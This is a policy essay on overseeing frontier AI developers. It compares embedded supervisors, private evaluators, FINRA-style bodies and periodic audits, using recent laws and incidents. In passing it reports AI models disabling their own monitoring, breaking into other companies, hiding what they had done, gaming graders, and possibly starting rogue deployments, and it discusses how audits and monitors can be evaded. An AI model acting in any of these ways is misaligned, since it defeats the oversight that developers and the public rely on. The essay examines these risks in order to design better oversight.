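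| Developers covered | Staff with teams of 15 | Staff with teams of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 | 60 |
| 5 | 75 | 100 |
| 10 | 150 | 200 |

The true number would probably be higher. The Federal Reserve is one of several agencies with staff inside American banks, and the table leaves out lawyers, security staff and specialists who would serve all the teams. AI developers have far fewer employees than the largest banks, which is a reason to expect a lower number, but their supervisors would have to work out how to measure the risks as well as check them.

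Funding should not be the obstacle. Financial regulators usually charge the firms they oversee, and two Wharton professors propose the same for an AI risk supervisor, according to *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a post on the blog A Plebe's Site that attacks the idea. Hiring a hundred people who understand frontier models well enough to question their developers is harder, because the developers would like to employ the same people at salaries no government pays. Wills hopes that some will come for the public purpose and the authority to make decisions. He may be right about the first few dozen, but the teams would need replacements every year.

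### Keeping supervisors independent

Wills and Bennett both accept that close supervision makes capture more likely. Capture can be material, as when an examiner goes easy on a firm that might later offer a job, or cultural, as when people who spend years among clever and well-paid colleagues start to share their views. Discretion makes both worse, because an examiner who decides not to act on a problem has usually broken no rule, and confidentiality keeps outsiders from finding out.

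Wills lists safeguards, many of which would cost something in what makes supervision useful:

- Supervisors move to another company at least every five years, and some of their work moves off the company's premises.
- They wait several years before they may work for a company they supervised.
- The agency runs more "horizontal" examinations, which study one issue across several companies.
- More than one agency supervises each company, and other organisations review the supervisors' work.
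- The agency hires people with different outlooks and gives someone the job of arguing against the prevailing view.

Rotation removes people just as they have come to know a company well, but Hughes would still shorten the limit for lead examiners to three years because AI changes faster than banking. A long wait before joining a developer would put off many of the experts the agency most needs, since few other employers want their skills. Horizontal examinations seem to offer the best balance of benefits and drawbacks. They let officials compare how several developers handle the same danger, which makes a lenient judgement easier to spot. Bank regulators turned to them after the 2008 crisis because they had missed the risks between banks by studying them one at a time.

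A supervisor with access to several developers' systems would be a prime target for spies, and *Experts Everywhere* argues that the US government is too prone to hacking and leaks to hold information about those systems at all. Bennett proposes that supervisors examine a model's inner workings at the company's offices and never take away a copy of its weights. This protects the most valuable files, but it also keeps examiners among the people whose outlook they are supposed to resist.

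## The case for independent evaluators instead of government staff

Some people who want to place outsiders inside AI companies would prefer that those outsiders not work for the government. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues for this in his September 2026 essay *Send Them In*. He thinks AI now advances too fast for the US government to keep reacting to one surprise after another, so the government should back private evaluators, secure their access to developers and act on what they report.

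Under Leicht's proposal, evaluators would go into a company after an incident and report what happened and what should change. He argues that officials will want to send somebody in after the next serious incident anyway. Without evaluators, they might impose export controls again, send in the National Security Agency (NSA), or demand information under the Defense Production Act. He complains that developers currently invite evaluators in when they choose to and give them six days.

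The second task is permanent oversight of the company. A few evaluators would follow its internal messages, look through its logs, sit in the cafeteria and ask executives for meetings, and they could contact government agencies directly. Like Ball and Ramakrishnan, Leicht wants to oversee the company more than the model, because the dangerous decision may be about how to set up a training run.

### Why not civil servants

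Leicht's most practical reason is that the government lacks the experts. The NSA can run some evaluations. He praises the staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, but doubts that it has the administration's trust. CAISI's director resigned in July after three months, according to *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief* (Mullick, 2026).

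He also wants to keep the work out of disputes between agencies. The Treasury, the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and several White House offices all have some interest in running AI policy. If one of them built a team of experts and another won control, the experts might be left with nothing to do. A private organisation could work for whichever agency won.

Evaluators also know the companies' safety teams already, understand the jargon, and can tell a joke from a serious remark. Leicht predicts that an internal discussion channel would go quiet if government officials joined it.

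Finally, he thinks permanent access would be too intrusive if the state held it directly, and cites the Chinese Communist Party's presence inside Chinese companies as a warning. Private evaluators would put some distance between political officials and a company's daily work.

The first two reasons may not last, since the government could hire experts and settle who is in charge. That fits Leicht's purpose, because he presents the scheme as a stopgap. The argument about intrusion should last longer, but his own design weakens it, because evaluators who report to the White House and take requests from it do little to separate the White House from the company.

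### Authority on loan

Leicht admits that evaluators would have little practical authority beyond what the government asks of them. They could investigate, advise and check, but an official would have to decide on any further action.

He expects such decisions to be made by phone. After an incident, the national cyber director might call OpenAI's chief executive and tell him to let the investigators in. If a developer seemed about to hand its research over to AI systems without enough control, the evaluators would call an official who could intervene.

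Leicht thinks the companies would comply with a phone call even though it is not a legal order, because OpenAI and Anthropic would not risk their stock market listings by suing, and Meta and xAI want good relations with the administration. He calls this objectionable and doubts it is quite constitutional. He would prefer a law, but did not expect Congress to pass one in time. Until Congress acts, the government could sign agreements with evaluators and later hire them under contract.

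His forecast about Congress has held so far. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, noted at the start of December that no new laws had followed the companies' September calls for oversight. But the companies' reasons to comply may change. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, Anthropic has now listed its shares, so it has a share price to protect instead of an upcoming listing.

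### The brokers' regulator as a model

A self-regulatory organisation, in which an industry writes and enforces its own rules, could give evaluators a firmer basis. Leicht thinks his scheme could operate within one, and most proposals for such a body use FINRA as their model.

FINRA is a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. It regulates brokers, licenses people who work in securities, monitors the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

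FINRA is more than a trade association because, as Thomas explains, membership is mandatory and its rules have the force of law. The rules need government approval, and the SEC can add to or delete from them. FINRA punishes violations itself, but a firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

Another advantage of a private board, according to Thomas, is that the president could not dismiss its governors, whereas he can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will after the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Leicht's evaluators would lack this protection because their influence would depend on the White House.

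In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body of this kind for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Models that scored high enough on a set of benchmarks would count as frontier models. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of hacking, biological threats and signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body might also coordinate a slowdown among the developers.

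At its longest, this review would last roughly the 20 business days that AEF-1 recommends. But it would still take place before launch, models would later have to pass it to be released, and Hassabis does not propose placing anyone inside the companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts his proposal with Amodei's plan for a federal agency that could block releases from the first day.

Others would add continuous oversight. Thomas wants the body's staff to audit developers at every stage, from choosing training data to monitoring after deployment. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, proposes that developers commit money and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. The access would include systems the companies use only internally.

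The Treasury's version was vaguer. In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources, described an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator, what tests it would run, or what the SEC would do.

The government then stepped back. The White House had drafted an executive order, but it stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly objected, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. By October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying executives who wanted limits should slow down without the government's help. HotNews.ro's *Secretarul Trezoreriei SUA îi compară pe șefii din AI cu Hannibal Lecter* reports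 that he likened them to the fictional killer Hannibal Lecter asking to be stopped before he killed again.

The three companies now plan their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself or how membership would work. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that no one had set out its enforcement powers either. So far the plan lacks the features that give FINRA its power: compulsory membership, binding rules and a supervising agency.

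### When the company disagrees

Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model, which the company's staff already use to write training code, has been switching off its own monitoring. The company believes this is a harmless bug and wants to keep using the model.

The White House Accord, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, is the closest thing to a common voluntary procedure. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company should have an internal team that checks its safety controls, an outside evaluator that also assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives both sets of reports and makes sure problems get fixed. An evaluator that found a problem would therefore raise it with the company's staff and then with the committee. If the committee sided with management, the procedure would end there, because the accord imposes no penalties and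 names no agency to supervise compliance.

The evaluator could then publish as much as its contract allowed. Under Leicht's scheme, it could also call an official, who might call the company. If the company still refused, the government would have to drop the matter or find an existing power to use, as it did with Claude Fable 5.

Companies sometimes hold back a model voluntarily. OpenAI, for instance, delayed a release after tests raised doubts about whether the model would follow instructions. But those tests were OpenAI's own, so the case is weak evidence of how a company would treat an outsider it thought was wrong.

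Thomas has worked out how a body like FINRA would handle violations. Its staff would record a problem as a possible violation, and if the company contested this, the two sides would try to agree on a settlement that fixed the fault. If they couldn't settle, there would be a formal decision, which the company could appeal as far as a federal court. The body could demand extra tests or stricter monitoring, while the agency would handle suspensions and large fines. The agency could also enforce the rules directly, and could penalise the body for failing to enforce them.

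This procedure works best when the company has broken a rule. If the danger were new, there might be no rule to enforce. The agency could then ask the body to write one by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate, but the model could cause harm in the meantime. Thomas does not specify whether a model already in use would keep running during an appeal, which could matter more than the appeal's outcome if the model may be tampering with its successor's training.

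A statute could settle that question in advance, as in ARI's blueprint, which would halt work until the dispute is resolved. In an essay of 30 November, Amodei went further than his June proposal and asked Congress for embedded evaluators and for government power to block training as well as releases. According to Hot Air's summary, the government would have to follow a defined administrative process. An evaluator would presumably report the danger to an agency, which would decide whether the risk was unacceptable and could order the company to stop. The company could contest the order but could not lawfully ignore it.

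No such federal law exists. Tam's *United States* describes several bipartisan bills that would require independent audits or create ways to suspend dangerous systems, but Congress has not passed them. The state laws it describes deal mainly with disclosure, incident reports and audits.

| Arrangement | Who settles the dispute | What can follow if the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | The company's management and board | The evaluator publishes what its contract allows |
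| Leicht's scheme | A government official, informally | Political pressure, or improvised use of an existing law |
| FINRA-type body | The body, then its supervising agency, then a court | Extra tests, stricter monitoring, fines or suspension |
| Statute of the kind Amodei wants | A government agency, under a set procedure | A binding order to stop training, internal use or release |

### Who writes the standards

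The most common objection to a FINRA-type body is that the companies would control it. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the fees that credit-rating agencies took from the issuers they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. They accept that having a majority of public governors helps, but warn that those governors can develop conflicts of interest over time. Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

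Supporters of such a body reply that good design can limit the companies' influence. Nguyen and colleagues would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools but not for decisions about what counts as "safe". Thomas would fund the body through a levy on providers of computing power, so that it would not depend on any one developer. He also expects members to want strict enforcement against their rivals.

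That rivalry would not protect companies outside the body. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance and makers of small custom models cannot. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which addresses much of this complaint, but strong open-weight models, which anyone can download, could still count as frontier models. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe says that many of the companies' safety concerns are sincere, but that cheaper rivals also threaten their business. SAFA would decide which models need evaluation, so its founders could influence which of those rivals had to pass its tests.

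Without an exemption from antitrust law, competitors who met to set limits on one another could also end up in court. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Thomas proposes that Congress exempt cooperation on safety.

### Who would do the work

Leicht concedes that there are too few capable evaluators. He considers METR the closest to being able to do the whole job, with Apollo Research catching up, and thinks it would be unreasonable to ask the government to rely on a single organisation. But he argues that official recognition would help evaluators recruit and grow. Money would also help, since a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year by Thomas's estimate. Nguyen and colleagues want stable careers in evaluation, and rules that stop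 people from using it as a stepping stone to a job at a developer.

The shortage also makes it harder to keep roles separate. The SAFA working group's list of possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, although the group had not yet approached everyone on the list. If she accepted while still leading METR, she would be advising the body that certifies organisations like her own.

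Leicht accepts that the rapport he values could make evaluators too gentle. He thinks the problem is worse now, while companies can choose whether to let evaluators in, and that a government mandate would let evaluators be tougher. He would also rotate staff and bring in more organisations. He still expects evaluators to have blind spots, so the government would need some of its own experts to oversee them. He argues that overseeing evaluators is easier than overseeing the training of a frontier model. That is probably true, but when an evaluator reports no problems, officials who know little about the models would struggle to tell whether it was lenient or there were none to find.

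## The case for published rules and periodic audits

Officials may struggle to tell whether a favorable evaluation reflects a safe company or a lenient evaluator, and the public would have even more trouble because a standing supervisor keeps most of what it learns private. People who distrust that arrangement prefer published rules, scheduled audits and lawsuits. Developers would know in advance what the law requires, auditors would check them against those rules and report publicly, and people harmed by a company's AI could sue.

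In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) start from the break-ins that came to light in July 2026. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three other companies months earlier without anyone noticing at the time. Freedman and Hadfield point out that the public knows about these incidents only because the companies chose to report them. They want licensed private verifiers to assess developers. Freedman has a stake in this proposal because he runs Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes it.

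The incidents are a good reason to let outsiders see company records, but an examiner with standing access might have found them too. Anyone who prefers audits also has to believe that supervision sacrifices too much openness and fairness.

### What supervision gives up

Examiners could treat two developers differently for the same gap in their monitoring of AI agents. One examiner might mention the gap in a meeting, accept a plan to fix it by summer and write nothing formal. The other might issue a supervisory finding with a 30-day deadline, and the second company might postpone a launch to meet it. Each decision may be sensible, but the second company wouldn't know how the first was treated, so it couldn't complain of unequal treatment, and neither company's customers would know about the gap. An examiner who relies on unwritten judgement invites the same suspicion of favouritism as the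 export controls on Claude Fable 5 did.

The postponed launch also gives a court little to review. American courts generally wait for an agency's final decision before hearing a challenge. Supervisors do much of their work before that point, through questions and advice that a company follows because it will need their goodwill later. If the examiner is too lenient, the public has even less recourse. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should normally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

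Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. If the first developer's agents do damage in May, the company can reply that the examiner knew about the gap and accepted the timetable. The agency then has a reason to defend the timetable, because criticising the company would mean criticising itself. The agency is also hard to sue. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the government was immune from a shareholder's claim that regulators had negligently supervised the daily business of a failing Texas savings association.

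### The secrecy of bank supervision

Bank supervision is confidential by law. Suppose examiners conclude that a bank is bad at measuring how much it would lose if interest rates rose. They issue a supervisory finding and lower the bank's rating, which runs from 1 (best) to 5. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, the examination report remains the Fed's property even in the bank's files. The bank may show it to directors and to employees who need it, and under certain conditions to outside lawyers and auditors. It may not tell shareholders, depositors or journalists about the finding or the rating without permission.

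The ban also covers passages in the bank's own memos that would reveal what the examiners said, and people who leak such information risk prosecution. Securities law may still require a listed bank to disclose its interest-rate losses, but the bank can't say that examiners criticised how it managed them. Journalists can't get the report through a freedom-of-information request either, because the federal act exempts bank examinations.

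The usual justification for secrecy is that a frank report could panic depositors into withdrawing their money and make a bank fail when the examiners only wanted it to fix a problem. Secrecy is also meant to encourage candour, since bankers may tell examiners more if they don't expect to read it in a newspaper, and examiners may write more bluntly.

When bank examiners' findings are confidential, the public loses a warning. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank could not read the examiners' criticisms of it until the Federal Reserve published them in April 2023, seven weeks after the bank collapsed. The public also cannot judge the supervisors while a bank is still open, because outsiders cannot tell whether an examiner missed a problem or found it and let it go unfixed.

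Only some of this justification applies to AI. A developer's customers have no deposits to withdraw, so the fear of a run mostly doesn't apply, though a bad finding could hurt a listed company's share price. The argument about candour applies about as well as it does in banking. Security may be a stronger reason for secrecy in AI than either of these. If a supervisor announced that a company's monitoring missed certain servers, thieves would know which servers to target until the company fixed the gap.

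### How an audit would work

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose many co-authors include Ball and Ramakrishnan, describes what a serious audit of a developer might involve. Auditors would check the company's claims about safety and security, then compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would consider risks including deliberate misuse, unintended model behavior, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use.

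How far a reader can trust an audit depends on what the auditors saw. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best of current practice. They recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI. At this end of the scale, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
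- AAL-3 would require auditors to take still less on trust. It is not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.
- AAL-4, which is not feasible yet either, would let auditors rule out any deception by the company that was serious enough to matter.

Auditors' access would grow with the level and scope of the audit. They might need to study a model's internals and how the company trained it, see how the company divides its computing power, read records of the company's decisions and interview staff. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise files too sensitive to share, although the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

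The levels also show a weakness in relying on audits today, because until AAL-4 becomes feasible, a clean report cannot rule out that the company hid something important. A supervisor who relies on the company's own summaries has the same problem, but can ask more questions the following week.

Brundage and colleagues accept that an accurate conclusion may become misleading "within days or weeks" as a company changes its models and software. They propose attaching conditions to each finding and withdrawing it automatically when a condition no longer holds. For example, an auditor might find that monitoring covers every research agent, provided the agents stay on their current servers. The finding would lapse if the company moved them.

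Auditors would check more often on things that change faster. They would periodically examine slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture in depth, carry out extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automatically monitor things that can change overnight, such as a model's responses through its API.

Auditors paid by the company have a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors and companies to disclose their financial ties, standardise contracts so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor, and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditing and industry. They also want a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one for the accountants of listed American companies.

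The company's board and executives would get the full audit report, as would regulators in some cases. Everyone else might get a summary or a redacted version. The advantage over bank supervision is that the public would at least know that an audit took place, what it covered and how much assurance the auditors claimed to offer.

### The laws that adopt audits

Illinois became the first state to require regular audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that California and New York have similar transparency laws but do not require an annual audit.

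Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

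Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The act entitles state officials to no more than a redacted copy. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can. Redaction is likely to cause disputes, as it already has at AI companies. The act also exempts the auditor's working papers from freedom-of-information requests if the state obtains them. Illinois therefore accepts much of the secrecy that critics dislike in bank supervision, though companies cannot keep the audit's existence or its main findings private.

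Another limit is that the audit tests compliance with the act, which mostly lets each developer write its own framework. A company could therefore pass by keeping weak commitments. ARI distinguishes compliance (following the framework) from adequacy (having a good enough framework). It would eventually let private verifiers help check compliance, but would always leave the government to judge adequacy, because that judgement shapes public policy.

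The penalties are modest. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the revenue threshold, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for OpenAI or Anthropic it would be far less. The Illinois act also gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. It provides for published rules and audits but leaves most of the liability to other law.

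California has so far regulated auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Developers have a reason to seek an audit because, if their AI harms someone, an audit that followed the state's standards will count as relevant evidence in court, though it will not settle the case.

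The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that an earlier version would have extended that ban for 12 months after the audit. The final law does not include the extension, so an auditor can accept a job at the company soon after signing the audit report.

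The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, would go further. According to BillTrack50's summary, licensed verifiers would assess the largest developers on an ongoing basis and judge whether their frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risk. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill because it would not write detailed technical standards into law. But a company could then learn what "adequate" means only from its verifier, which would bring back some of the uncertainty that published rules should remove.

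Verifiers might also face few consequences for a careless report. According to the privacy association IAPP, an earlier draft of the bill required audits twice a year but shielded verifiers from liability. In Fathom (2026), the group's statement on the introduced bill, the main check on verifiers is that the government could revoke their licences if their work proved unreliable.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. Congress had not passed the bill at the start of December. If it passes in its present form, it will override state audit requirements, perhaps before the first Illinois audit.

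| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Must developers undergo audits? | Main date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | Yes, every year | Audits begin in January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | No | Criteria for verifiers due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | No, it regulates the auditors | Register due by January 2029 |
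| Federal FRONTIER Act | Not passed | Yes, the largest developers | None yet |

### The supervisors' reply

Supporters of supervision answer that companies can game an audit, as they can any fixed test. In the month before the auditors arrive, a company can update its records, coach its staff and finish overdue repairs. This objection is weaker when auditors examine the whole year. If they ask for logs from a random week in March, a company that behaved badly that week would have to falsify the logs to hide it. Preparation works better for matters that leave few records, such as whether managers listen to the safety team.

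The more serious problem is that annual audits are too infrequent for the pace of AI development. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and by September OpenAI had released both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. An annual audit that ended in April would have covered neither. If a company weakened its monitoring the week after the auditors left, the public might not read about it for more than a year, because the company would have 30 days after the next audit to publish. Illinois partly fills the gap by requiring companies to report serious incidents and to send the state summaries of internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months, but the companies write both the reports and the summaries themselves.

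The automated monitoring and extra reviews that Brundage and colleagues propose are a better answer. But the more auditors use these, the more they resemble embedded evaluators, and the remaining disagreement is mainly about power. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom itself wants the government to have tools to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is close. An official who decides when to use such tools has much of the discretion that supporters of audits wanted to avoid.

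### Which losses design could repair

The loss from secrecy is probably the easiest to reduce. A law could require a supervisor to publish each finding once the company has fixed the problem, or after a set period if it hasn't. There is a precedent in banking, where federal regulators must normally publish their final enforcement orders but may delay one if publication would seriously threaten the bank. The Federal Reserve also published stress-test results for 19 named bank holding companies in 2009, during the financial crisis, without setting off runs on the weaker ones. A delayed finding about one AI model might be obsolete by the time it appeared, but a finding about how a company makes decisions would stay useful for longer.

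Published findings would also help companies spot unequal treatment, because each could compare its own case with the others. Some plans would publish only combined results. ARI, for example, would keep developers' reports on automated research confidential and issue an annual summary. That would protect secrets but do little for fairness, since companies couldn't use a summary to see how others were treated. Publishing individual cases without names would not hide the developers' identities for long, because there are only a handful of developers.

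A company could challenge a supervisor's binding demands in court if the law required the supervisor to put them in writing, with reasons, and allowed a quick appeal. This would not help with informal advice, which a company may follow because it fears a binding demand. It also would not help the public when a supervisor is too lenient, because the company would have no reason to appeal.

To address shared blame, legislators could borrow California's rule on audits and make a supervisor's knowledge relevant but not conclusive when someone sues the developer. They could also require supervisors to record why they closed a matter without acting, and let an inspector general read those records. Inspectors general already review how federal regulators supervised a bank when its failure costs the deposit insurance fund a large sum. For AI, they would also need to conduct such reviews regularly,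 because the first large failure might be the one that supervision was meant to prevent.

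## Does embedding escape the short window?

An embedded team gets the final model no sooner than an outside tester does. If the company finishes the model ten working days before launch, both have ten working days with it. The embedded team also has the months before that, but it can use them only for work that doesn't need the final model.

### Which work can start early

At any time of year, reviewers can test a company's security, its monitoring of AI agents and its procedures for stopping a deployment, because these checks depend little on which model comes out next. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes such a review at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start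 a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. METR designed the review to be repeated periodically, regardless of when models are released. The findings still go out of date, and METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

Reviewers can also study a model while the company is training it. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) divides this work into three types:

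- In checkpoint tests, evaluators look for warning signs, such as a model that behaves well only to get through training unchanged.
- In data inspections, they examine the examples and tasks the model learned from and how the company scored its answers. A broken scoring rule might have rewarded deception, for instance.
- In process reviews, they read a record of what the developer noticed during training and what it changed in response.

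Process reviews cover parts of a model's training history that no test of the finished model can. Suppose staff see alarming text in a model's chain of thought and add training examples with nicer-looking reasoning. This may be sensible once, but doing it many times may teach the model to keep alarming thoughts out of its chain of thought. A tester who sees only the final version can't tell how often it happened.

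Apollo Research points out that testing the final model delays the launch, but evaluators can review training as it happens.

The remaining tests need the final model together with its safeguards, because the results depend on the exact combination that customers will get. Reviewers must check whether a determined user can get past the refusals and filters, and whether hidden instructions on a web page can take control of the model, an attack known as prompt injection. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings where it acted as an agent, but that its safeguards closed the gap in practice. A reviewer who tested the model without its safeguards would have reported a decline that customers were unlikely to notice.

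This last part of a review has probably grown. In January 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* explained that developers had mostly justified releases by showing that their models could not cause serious harm. Once a model can, the developer has to show that its countermeasures work. OpenAI's strongest models have reached that point, at least for hacking.

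### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that six reviewers get ten working days with a final model, or 60 person-days. If an adequate review takes 200 person-days, they will not complete one, however skilled they are.

Now suppose the same six people have already spent 80 working days inside the company. That gives them another 480 person-days to examine the company and the training. Only the work that needs the final model has to fit into the last ten days, so the review fits if that work takes at most 60 of the 200 person-days, or 30%.

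| Share of the review that needs the final model | Person-days needed in the last ten days | Person-days available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 60 | Fits, with 20 to spare |
| 30% | 60 | 60 | Just fits |
| 50% | 100 | 60 | 40 short |

At 50%, six people need almost 17 working days with the final model. The company can postpone the launch by seven working days, or it can launch on time with 40% of the final-model work undone. An embedded evaluator cannot force the company to delay. With four extra reviewers, the team could in theory finish on time, but the four would know the company no better than any other newcomer. Some tests also take the same time regardless of team size. For example, Anthropic's bug bounty for Opus 4.8, which paid outsiders for the flaws they found, ran for a week.

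Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that a team this small could do the job. Quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that six people with an employee's access would also have as much to read as employees do, and would spend most of their time keeping up. In the example, the early work at a 20% share takes 160 of the 480 person-days, so the team could spend two-thirds of its time reading and still finish.

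Krell also thinks that six people can cover only a small part of such a company, and the example may be too generous on this point. If an adequate review takes 400 person-days, a 20% share is 80 person-days, which no longer fits in the short window. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its six people at OpenAI will spend their four months studying only whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls.

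The calculation also assumes that reviewers won't have to repeat early work. If *f* is the share of the review that needs the final model and *r* is the share of the early work that reviewers must repeat on it, the review fits the window when *f* + *r*(1 − *f*) is at most 0.3. Reviewers can therefore repeat at most an eighth of the early work if 20% of the review needs the final model, and a little over a fifth if 10% does.

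### How much changes between checkpoints

Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model in the spring of 2026, changed considerably before its final version. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that the model sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and that earlier versions, in rare cases, seemed to hide what they had done. IST, a security and technology think tank, reports in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions. Anthropic called the final version "greatly improved" but did not claim that the behaviour had disappeared.

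An embedded team that had tested the earlier versions would therefore have had to repeat many of its alignment tests. Its earlier findings would still have been valuable, because Anthropic's staff were already using the model and a tester who arrived at the end would have been less likely to see the concealment.

The improvement is hard to interpret because training may have removed the bad behaviour or taught the model when to avoid it. Apollo Research argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses its moments well and its reasoning is too obscure for people to predict what it would do in other situations. Apollo thinks scheming is probably easier to detect during training than at the end, but says it is "very uncertain". Anthropic could inspect every version of Mythos Preview, but Redwood Research notes that the company was only "moderately confident" that the final one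 had no unknown tendencies that would add to the risk.

Models can also get worse during training. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores its attempts receive, models can increasingly favour what the grader seems to reward over what the user asked for. A good result halfway through training is therefore weak evidence about the finished model.

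Dangerous abilities are probably more stable. Anthropic tested for them on two partly trained versions of Claude Opus 4.6 as well as the final one, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. If an early version can help to build a weapon, the final model almost certainly can too, unless the developer deliberately removes the ability. If the early version can't, reviewers have to test again later, but this should be quicker because they have already written the test and fixed its faults.

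Embedded reviewers may face other short windows earlier in development. IST reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it let Mythos Preview work more widely as an internal agent. In one working day, six reviewers have six person-days, a tenth of what they have before the public launch in the example. If the most serious danger comes from internal use, they would also need to do much of their work before that day.

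### When the safeguards are finished

A developer can influence how much of the review has to wait for the new model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists several defences against hackers: the model's training, a monitor that watches conversations, action against individual users, access based on trust, and security controls. Only the training is part of the model, so OpenAI could in principle finish much of the rest early and let reviewers attack it on an older model. Reviewers would still need to check the defences against the new model, which might get around them, but some of their work would already be done.

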